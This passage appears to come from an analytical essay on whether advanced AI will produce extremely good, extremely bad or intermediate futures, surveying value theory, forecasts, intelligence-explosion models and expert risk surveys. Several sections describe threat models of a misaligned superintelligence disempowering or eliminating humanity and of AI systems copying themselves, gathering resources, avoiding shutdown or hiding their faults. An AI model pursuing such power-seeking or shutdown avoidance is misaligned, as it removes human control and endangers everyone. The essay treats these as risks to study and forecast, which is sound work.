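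The critic also objects that the factors never fall below zero, even though people could easily create a future worse than extinction. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because the product of two negative factors is positive. Moorhouse replied to a similar complaint in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the same forum. He said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they did not consider such futures very unlikely or unimportant.

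### Does value level off?

A natural reply is that more of a good thing adds little beyond a certain point. If a happy, free planet achieves most of what matters, many futures are nearly as good as the best. The dispute therefore depends on how value grows with resources.

On a linear view, twice as many resources, used equally well, produce twice as much value. On this view, a common-sense utopia would achieve almost none of the best feasible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of that value, unless someone put the other galaxies to good use. Getting close to the best feasible value would also require using the resources for almost exactly the right things, because the best uses are probably far better than typical ones.

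The linear view also has the unattractive implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this can seem fanatical. This implication is a good reason to think that value has a ceiling.

They answer that most views with a ceiling also make the target narrow. One such view applies the ceiling to the value of the whole universe. If the universe is vast and contains many other civilisations, humanity contributes only a tiny part of the total. A curve is nearly straight over a very short stretch, so in practice this view leads to the same conclusions as the linear one.

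The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes, in which case the result depends on how one combines good and bad. Suppose the ceiling is 1, one common-sense utopia scores 0.5, and a million of them score almost 1. Suppose also that alongside the million there is one region as bad as one utopia is good. If one subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, the equivalent of 999,999 utopias remains, and the score is still almost 1. If one applies the ceiling to the good and the bad separately, the bad region subtracts 0.5 from a good score of almost 1. The total is then just under 0.5, so the future is not mostly great even though there is only one bad region for a million utopias.

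Subtracting first makes a great future much easier to reach, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this method also has a strange result. If a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness cancelled out, a single extra utopia around one star would make the whole future mostly great. But nobody is likely to face such a universe, and many people will find this result easier to accept than betting a happy civilisation on a 0.001% chance.

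Someone unsure which view is right could average the scores each view gives a future, but Moorhouse and MacAskill call this method arbitrary because it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every view. In one of their examples, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a view without a ceiling and 0.8 on each of two views with one. With equal weights, the average is about 0.53, just enough for a mostly-great future. The methods they find more plausible give the view without a ceiling more influence.

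### Trade between people with different values

Even a narrow target is reachable if enough people aim at it. In a companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best and act on it, even with advice from superintelligent AI. People may learn moral truths, if there are any, and not care about them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to come to agree. Great wealth may not make people altruistic either. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

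They are more hopeful about trade, which does not require people to agree on what is good. Suppose that most people want common-sense utopia and a minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it wants. People may also be able to combine their aims. If some care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who have both.

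Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* makes a more general argument, using deep ecologists and animal welfarists as an example. Unless two sets of values are complete opposites, a compromise can usually give each side more than it could expect from a fight for total control. A fight with even odds gives each side half of what it wants on average, while a good compromise might give each 70%.

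Cooperation can also help when people share a moral goal but care about it only a little. Imagine 1,000 people who each value a pound spent on themselves at 1 and a pound spent on ending poverty at 0.01. Nobody has a reason to give alone. But if everyone gives a pound, each person gives up 1 and gains 10. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* concludes that this kind of coordination could matter a great deal for how well the future goes.

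Trade fails when two groups both want as many resources as possible and have incompatible uses for them. It can also fail if a few people hold all the power, because they may not include anyone with the right values. Someone who does not care about animals could also threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. If people carry out even a small share of such threats, the suffering could outweigh much of the good.

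Moorhouse and MacAskill work through how trade would turn out under different assumptions about value.

| Assumption about value | If people carry out some serious threats | If people prevent such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable ceiling; bad subtracted from good first; bad does not weigh much more than good | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
| The same, but bad weighs much more than good | Unlikely | Likely |
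| Reachable ceiling; good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No ceiling | Uncertain at best | Unlikely, unless other groups' aims happen to be compatible |

If people can prevent threats, the likelihood of utopia depends mainly on whether value levels off at a point that humanity can reach. If it does, many groups can each be satisfied with a small share of the universe; otherwise, each group loses out whenever a galaxy goes to someone else's aims. Evidence about AI cannot settle this, because two people could agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about whether the result is mostly great.

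MacAskill's estimate has changed with these arguments. He once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10%. These figures are averages, not the probability of utopia. If every surviving future achieved 7% of the best possible value, the average would be 7%, but the chance of a mostly-great future would be zero.

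A low score on this scale is also a poor guide to how good life would be for the people living it. In the forum discussion, Moorhouse warned against imagining futures that score near zero as barren, since common-sense utopia could be one of them and still be "wildly better than the world today". It would clearly count as a Heaven outcome. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that the best futures are a narrow target, but leaves open whether humanity will hit it. Someone can accept the argument completely and still think a Heaven outcome is likely.

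### What forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, it asked about health, wealth and happiness under different rates of AI progress up to 2030. The table gives the experts' median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

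| Measure | Recent level | Forecast under rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million (2023) | 500,000 in 2050 |
| US life expectancy | 79 years (2023) | 95 years in 2100 |
| Growth in advanced economies | About 2% a year | 5% in 2050 |
| Growth in emerging and developing economies | 4.4% (2025) | Close to 6% in 2050 |

The experts expected 1.65 million deaths from the three diseases in 2050 and a life expectancy of 85 in 2100 if progress is slow. Their forecasts imply that rapid progress would save more than a million lives a year and add a decade to the average American life.

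Forecasts of global life satisfaction, however, show little change. The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6 whatever the rate of AI progress, and no group's median exceeded 6.1 in any scenario. Respondents noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely changed the average. Some expected the new wealth to go to a few people, or AI to leave people without a purpose.

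These forecasts are far more modest than Amodei's hopes. He suggested that people might live to 150 once powerful AI had been around for five to ten years, whereas the experts expected Americans to reach 95 by 2100. In his dream scenario, poor countries grow at 20% a year and catch up with rich ones. The experts expected AI to add more to growth in rich countries, partly because automation could remove the factory jobs that have usually helped poor countries develop. Many respondents also doubted that new drugs would greatly reduce deaths from the three diseases in the near term, because the main obstacles are poverty and weak health systems. Amodei shares that worry, and thought perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

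The gap may partly reflect different assumptions about the technology, since "rapid progress" need not mean the millions of tireless geniuses Amodei describes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) objects to an earlier question that made respondents choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. That is less of a problem here because respondents were given a scenario and only had to say what would follow from it, but they may have pictured it differently.

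Whether the forecast gains would count as a Heaven outcome depends partly on how far they exceed ordinary progress. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. The experts forecast a rise of 16 years between 2023 and 2100, so rapid AI progress would extend lives only slightly faster than medicine and rising living standards did over the previous 77 years. Growth of 5% a year would be a bigger break with the past. If it continued, output in rich countries would double every 14 years instead of every 35.

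The flat satisfaction scores are harder to interpret. People may judge their lives by standards that rise as conditions improve. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar effect, in which each improvement soon seems normal. A parent whose child no longer risks dying of malaria may give the same score as before and still be much better off. People also value things that the score doesn't measure. The experts' median forecast was that American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid, although a minority of heavy users raises the average.

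Even allowing for this, the median forecasts describe a good Intermediate outcome. People live longer and are much richer, but they still die of preventable diseases, and the gap between rich and poor countries may last for generations. Much better outcomes remain possible, and the typical expert thought that, under rapid progress, there was a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10% in 2050. Surveys that ask directly for the probability of an "extremely good" outcome are a better guide to how likely Heaven is than these forecasts.

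## Why do others expect one extreme or the other?

Anyone who forecasts American life expectancy in 2100 assumes that something like today's society will still exist. Some researchers doubt this and make a two-peaked forecast, with most of the probability near Heaven and Hell and little in between. Most of them argue that machines far more capable than people would soon bring about one extreme or the other. Nick Bostrom reaches a related conclusion by asking how long any intermediate condition can last.

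### Machines that outmatch people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect the catastrophic extreme. They mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), almost literally, as a claim about any superintelligence built with methods like today's.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training. They do not write its goals into it, and they cannot read its goals from those numbers. The system may end up with a goal that merely happened to go with good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, though people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

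A superintelligence would therefore probably want things its makers never intended, and few of those things would require healthy, free people. Even if it hated no one, it would have reasons to remove people, because they occupy land, use energy and might build a rival machine. Once it could run factories and power stations without human help, it would also have the means to do so.

People could share the world with such a machine only if they controlled it indefinitely or it chose to leave them a good share. Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither. They think control has to work the first time, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. The same assumption about power leads to the upper peak, because a machine with the right goals could end disease and poverty. The quality of the future would therefore depend almost entirely on the machine's goals.

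The argument gives reason to expect one extreme or the other only if someone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban attempts to build one.

Strange goals also might not lead to extinction. A machine with a whole galaxy could leave people the Earth while giving up very little, so even slight concern for them might be enough for it to spare them. People might then live well under a ruler they could not remove. Under the definitions above, this is disempowerment and counts as Hell, however pleasant it is. A forecaster who graded futures only by how well people live would put many of these cases in the middle, so part of the gap between the peaks comes from the definitions.

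### AI that speeds up AI research

People would have little chance to adapt if machines overtook them suddenly. The main reason to expect a sudden change is that AI can do AI research. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that people make the easiest improvements first. Progress accelerates only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

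Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) try to answer the question in their title, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by estimating whether it would. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They first estimate the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. If an AI needs half a million tokens to do one day of a researcher's work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems.

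A larger workforce speeds up progress only if new ideas do not become too hard to find. In their model, once AI does all the research, the growth rate of software quality *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Here λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1.

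Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

These estimates are uncertain. The central values of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would slow down instead. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from that growth. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, as well as training time, which can be three months or more for a single model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord finds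 that the most extreme kind of runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes matters a great deal.

AI already does much of the work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did largely on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These are the company's own figures, and the research and development shares are based on ratings made by its own models. The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. Research can stay slow after AI has taken over most of the tasks if the remaining ones hold it up, as a planning permit can hold up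 a building project.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine how much more productive research becomes when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their model, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Their rough estimate is 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, after a gain of some 16 points since early 2025. Growth of 9% a point compounds to a fourfold increase over 16 points, while 15% a point would have made the engineers about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising. They also cite OpenAI's report that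 the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months.

This is weak evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, since Cunningham and colleagues admit they have almost no direct data on the most important quantity. Watching for a sudden jump in progress may not help much either. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without the loop. In August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that one measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

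Faster research would make both extremes more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought essay, describes decades of progress squeezed into years or months, with longer healthy lives and enough wealth for everyone to live like today's billionaires. It also warns of an AI takeover. Chan and colleagues add that some defences would fall behind attacks. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself and people would still have to manufacture the vaccines and inject them one person at a time.

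### Winners nobody can remove

Faster research could also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals, which is a modest lead at today's pace. If its research then becomes ten times as fast and theirs doesn't speed up, it can do in three months what takes them two and a half years.

Chan and colleagues think that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Inside a country, rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, but automated soldiers and officials might never refuse. Every ruler also eventually dies, whereas software does not age. A group that seized power with AI, or an AI system that seized power for itself, might therefore keep it permanently, which researchers call lock-in.

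*Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's announcement of the *AI 2027* scenario, outlines both possibilities. If the AI has the wrong goals, it could move against humanity as early as 2030, after automating enough of the economy to survive without humans. If it has the right goals, power by default passes to ten to a hundred technology magnates and members of the US executive branch. Alexander expects this group to be too divided for a crushing dictatorship, but says one could fairly call its rule "technofeudalism". Meanwhile, humanity starts to settle space.

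Technofeudalism is hard to classify as Heaven or Hell. Lock-in makes a future permanent but not necessarily extreme, and a society could stay rich, unequal and dull for a million years. The lock-in argument supports a two-peaked forecast only if permanent winners would treat everyone else very well or very badly. They might, because a ruler whom nobody can remove doesn't need to compromise, and many of today's middling political outcomes come from compromise. But several rulers who had to bargain with one another would still compromise.

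Lock-in also requires someone to get far enough ahead. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the technology might spread quickly enough to preserve a balance of power, and that AI might help defenders more than attackers.

### How long can the middle last?

Bostrom's argument applies even if no company or machine wins a race. He divides humanity's long-term futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Posthumanity here means any radical change in the human condition, such as people living for many centuries or running as software on computers.

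Bostrom doubts that recurrent collapse, in which civilisation keeps falling apart and recovering, could go on indefinitely. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every new civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone.

In a plateau scenario, technology stops advancing, either now or at a somewhat higher level. It would be a strange coincidence if it stopped now, after six generations of exceptionally fast change. A later stop needs an explanation, and Bostrom finds the usual ones weak. The laws of physics seem to allow much more than people have achieved. Difficulty would only delay progress, as long as people can break the problem into manageable steps. Some technologies may be too complex for that, but a plateau would require every route to a posthuman condition to be blocked, including biotechnology and AI.

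Humanity might also choose to stop, but then every country would have to stop, and none could resume for tens of thousands of years. Surveillance strong enough to enforce this might itself transform human life. A permanent ban on superintelligence faces the same problem, though a temporary one could give people time to make the technology safer.

The longer the period, the less likely civilisation is to stay within the narrow range that Bostrom calls the human condition. He gives no yearly rate, but suppose that humanity has a 0.2% chance each year of leaving this range for good, in either direction. The chance of having left after *n* years is then 1 − 0.998^*n*, which is 18% after a century and 86% after a thousand years. Someone who believed this could, without contradiction, predict an Intermediate outcome for this century and an extreme one for the millennium.

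The figure for the millennium depends heavily on a constant and known rate.

| Yearly chance of leaving the middle | Left after 100 years | Left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% throughout | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% throughout | 2% | 18% |
| 1% for 50 years, then 0.01% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.2% at first, then falling by a hundredth of itself each year | 12% | 18% |
| Either zero or 0.4%, with even odds | 17% | 49% |

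Bostrom himself gives reasons why the rate might fall. The next few centuries could be a critical phase in which people invent most of the dangerous technologies. If humanity survives them, superintelligent planning and settlements on other planets could make later extinction much less likely. A very stable political system with strong surveillance powers could also keep civilisation in its current state. If the rate falls fast enough, as in the fourth row, humanity might never leave the middle. The rate could also rise, for example if AI starts to speed up its own development.

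The last row shows the effect of not knowing the rate. The average rate is still 0.2%, but in half of the cases nothing ever happens, so the chance that humanity has left the middle after a thousand years is only 49%. Every century spent in the middle would also be evidence for the lower rate.

Even if humanity is certain to leave the human condition, the result may not be Heaven or Hell. Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean a level of technology, and people could reach it and still be miserable, or merely content. A posthuman civilisation could also fall back to a lower level, whereas extinction is permanent. His argument gives much stronger reason to expect enormous change than to expect that the future will probably be either very good or very bad.

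### Arguments against two peaks

Lovre rejects the two-peaked view in the essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* of future value. Lovre thinks the view comes largely from a simplified story popular on LessWrong, in which humanity either solves alignment before a very powerful AI arrives and gets something close to utopia, or fails and dies. Lovre expects a future more like the present, shaped by compromise among many groups.

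One reason in the essay's self-described "quick and dirty list" is that progress will probably be gradual. Lovre expects weaker AI systems to have changed the world by the time a superintelligence could build advanced nanotechnology, and expects those changes to make society more resilient on the whole. Alexander similarly hopes that people will learn from the failures of intermediate machines. Both arguments fail if those machines can hide their faults. Gradual progress also does not guarantee safety. Paul Christiano, whom Semafor describes as a longstanding believer that AI would develop relatively gradually, warned in September 2026 of a near-term loss of control.

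Lovre also expects AI abilities to be uneven, so a machine could be superhuman at mathematics but not at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues make this more precise by distinguishing the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve AI software from the broad ones that affect the whole economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to run. AI might therefore improve quickly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while progress stays slow in messier fields.

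Unevenness can also stop the loop. If AI can improve only some of the processes used to train a model, the remaining processes limit the total gain (Amdahl's law). Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" in that case.

This is probably the best argument for a lasting intermediate future, because it allows AI research to accelerate without any machine becoming able to do everything. But narrow abilities can be dangerous. A system that was superhuman only at breaking into computers could do enormous damage, and one superhuman at AI research might discover how to learn the missing skills. Cunningham and colleagues accept that narrow progress could spread to other skills in this way.

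Lovre gives another reason to expect both peaks to be lower. Alignment may be fairly easy, which makes Hell less likely. But the best futures are also less likely, because people may not use aligned AI for very ambitious moral projects, such as working out what humanity would want if it were wiser and then acting on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's narrow target is also a reason to expect a lower upper peak, if that peak includes only near-best futures.

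Finally, Lovre thinks people will find it easier to trade with AI systems than others suppose. A worker can gain from trade with someone who is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what they do relatively best. But this assumes that neither side can take the other's property. Suppose the land and energy needed to support one person would let an AI produce goods worth 100, while the person produces goods worth 5. Both can gain from trade if the person's property is secure, but the AI could gain more by taking the land. Trade therefore protects people only if they have laws or weapons the AI has to respect, or something it cannot take by force. Lovre suggests treating AI systems well now, partly to show future ones that humans are willing to cooperate.

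### What happened when the two sides talked

People who disagree this much might move closer together if they had time to examine each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt at this in April and May 2023, after the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had revealed large disagreements. Of the 22 participants, the concerned ones were all specialists in relevant fields and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, here meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views about 2100 as much as possible.

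| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' forecasts changed very little. The concerned group came down by five percentage points, but its final forecast was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. They had spent weeks on the same arguments, so ignorance of the other side's case is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

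They agreed much more about the next thousand years. That question was also broader, since "severe harm" included major falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction. These figures don't show how much of the agreement came from the longer period and how much from the wider range of harms.

Neither group's forecasts fit a constant yearly risk. If the sceptics' 0.12% risk by 2100 continued at the same rate, it would reach only about 1.5% in a thousand years, far below their forecast of 30% for that period. They must have expected the risk to grow after 2100, or most of the harm to fall short of an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's 20% would reach about 94%, but they forecast only 40%, even though the thousand-year question covered more kinds of harm. They seem to have expected something like Bostrom's critical phase, with much of the danger in this century and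 far less afterwards. This interpretation is rough, because individual forecasts in such small groups can differ widely from the median. The forecasts also date from the spring of 2023, well before AI wrote most of the code at any company developing it.

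## What probabilities do experts and forecasters give?

Twenty-two people who already disagreed are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general expect. Larger surveys go back more than a decade, and several covered both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Their results are hard to compare because the organisers asked different groups of people about different events.

### Five grades of outcome

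In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and how it would turn out. Respondents saw about a one-in-three chance that it would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Because that figure includes outcomes that are only "bad", which could mean mass unemployment, it is an upper limit on the probability they gave to "extremely bad" ones.

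AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked a similar question of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

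According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people took part in the first survey in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median probability for each outcome: 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. These medians add up to only 80%.

The missing 20% arises because each grade's median is taken separately, and the respondent in the middle for one grade may be near the end for another. An example with three imaginary respondents shows how misleading a sum of medians can be.

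| Respondent | Extremely good | In between | Extremely bad | Both extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| Median | 5% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Mean | 18.3% | 63.3% | 18.3% | 36.7% |

The medians for the two extremes add up to 10%, although two of the three respondents think an extreme outcome is as likely as not. Only A gives the good extreme a high probability, and only B gives the bad extreme one, so both medians are low. Adding the means avoids this problem. The two means of 18.3% sum to 36.7% (after rounding), which is also the average of the three respondents' own totals.

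Calculating the total probability that researchers give to the two extremes therefore requires the mean estimates. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports several of these for 2023, and the rest can be found by subtraction.

| Grade | Mean probability, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% |
| On balance good | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
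| On balance bad | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 9% |

These figures make more sense as average probabilities than as shares of respondents, though The Decoder words them as if 9% of researchers expected a disaster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so the 52% for the top two grades can't be the share of optimists.

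The two extremes together get 32%, so "low probability" is a poor description of them combined. It is a reasonable description of the extremely bad grade alone, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, if "low" only means that the event probably won't happen. The three middle grades get the other 68%, so the average researcher considered an Intermediate outcome about twice as likely as an extreme one.

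That comparison is rough because the grades don't quite match Heaven and Hell. "Rapid growth in human flourishing" is much easier to achieve than Heaven and could describe the post-war boom, so some of the 23% belongs in the middle. The 9% may leave out part of Hell, since a respondent who expects people to live comfortably under machine rulers might call that outcome good.

The average probability is highest for "on balance good" and falls toward both extremes, which gives little support to a two-peaked forecast. Many researchers gave some probability to both extremes, so much of the uncertainty was within individuals, not between two groups certain of opposite outcomes. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of the net optimists, who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the net pessimists gave extremely good ones at least a 5%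 chance.

These answers are now three years old. The Decoder notes that respondents in 2023 already rated the extremes somewhat less likely than those in 2022 did. The 2022 survey went to researchers who had published at only two conferences, while the 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals, but Grace and colleagues did not find that the wider range of venues made a notable difference to opinions.

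### Extinction or lasting loss of control

AI Impacts also asked researchers directly for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The most general version of the question had 1,321 respondents in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

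The median is the same as for the extremely bad grade, but the mean is much higher than 9%. This is surprising because the question with five grades assumes that high-level machine intelligence gets built, and the direct question does not. If both described the same event, the direct question should get the lower estimate. Respondents may have thought of forms of disempowerment that they would not call extremely bad. The format may also matter. Someone who divides 100% among five grades can raise the worst one only by lowering others, whereas someone who gives a single number might write 50% to mean "I have no idea". A few such answers would raise the mean a lot and hardly affect the median.

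Researchers answered the latest survey in the series in December 2024, and it appeared in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio describes the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

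The general question now had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Portfolio covers only extremely bad outcomes, so it gives no newer figure to replace the 23% for extremely good ones.

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when just a few people change their minds and push the share answering at least 10% past half. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

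The spread of answers is more informative than the change. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, evidently the same one, as 1%, 10% and 25%. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", which slightly overstates the disagreement. The lower quartile means that about three-quarters of the researchers agree that the risk is real, putting the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% or more. But the highest quarter of estimates are at least 25 times as large as the lowest quarter.

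Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry more about other problems, such as deepfakes, which already exist. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

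### The people who didn't answer

Nine out of ten invited researchers did not respond to the latest survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate the field's concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers this criticism for the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. The invitations did not reveal the topic, and AI Impacts paid participants and sent many reminders so that people without strong opinions would also reply.

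People who quit the survey partway through could not have changed the median much. Grace considers a case in which the least worried 5% dropped out before the end and another 5% skipped the last question about extinction. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which was still a probability of 5%.

People who never started the survey are a bigger problem. AI Impacts compared the demographics of respondents and non-respondents, but people with similar demographics can have different views about extinction. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. They made up 51% of the latest sample, but would then be about 34% of all those invited. The median for the whole field would be below 10%, though about a third of researchers would still put the risk at 10% or more. The bias could be much stronger, but the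 published comparisons don't suggest that it is.

Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thought everyone had about a 50% chance of dying because of superintelligence. Both spoke up in September 2026 to support a colleague who had resigned in alarm, so their estimates can't be treated as representative of researchers who kept quiet.

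### How the choice of people changes the result

Several other groups have answered nearly the same question about extinction and disempowerment, with very different results.

| Group | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | None | About 50% | 50.5% |

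The safety leaders were 59 people who were due to attend a summit on existential risk and agreed to make their answers public. Their estimates covered only the period up to 2100, which should make them lower, but their median was still two and a half times the AI researchers' median.

The most likely explanation is that people seldom make a career of preventing a disaster they think is very unlikely. The lowest answer in the group was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who think human-level AI is a century away also have less reason to work on its dangers, so the group's median date for it, 2033, has a similar bias. The organisers acknowledged that their sample leaned towards people already convinced that the risk deserves attention. A commenter on the published results thought the organisers had chosen guests largely for their agreement with one cluster of ideas,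 which he thought represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject, and had told them to read memos by its most prominent proponents. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos.

The safety leaders may still be right, and some may have joined the field because they had studied the arguments more carefully than the average machine-learning researcher. But a survey of people who found an argument convincing can't show how convincing it is to others who study it.

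Answers within the group ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Some respondents interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future without humans as disempowerment if what people want on reflection still had a major influence on it. Even so, the median safety leader gave humanity a 75% chance of reaching 2100 without extinction or permanent disempowerment.

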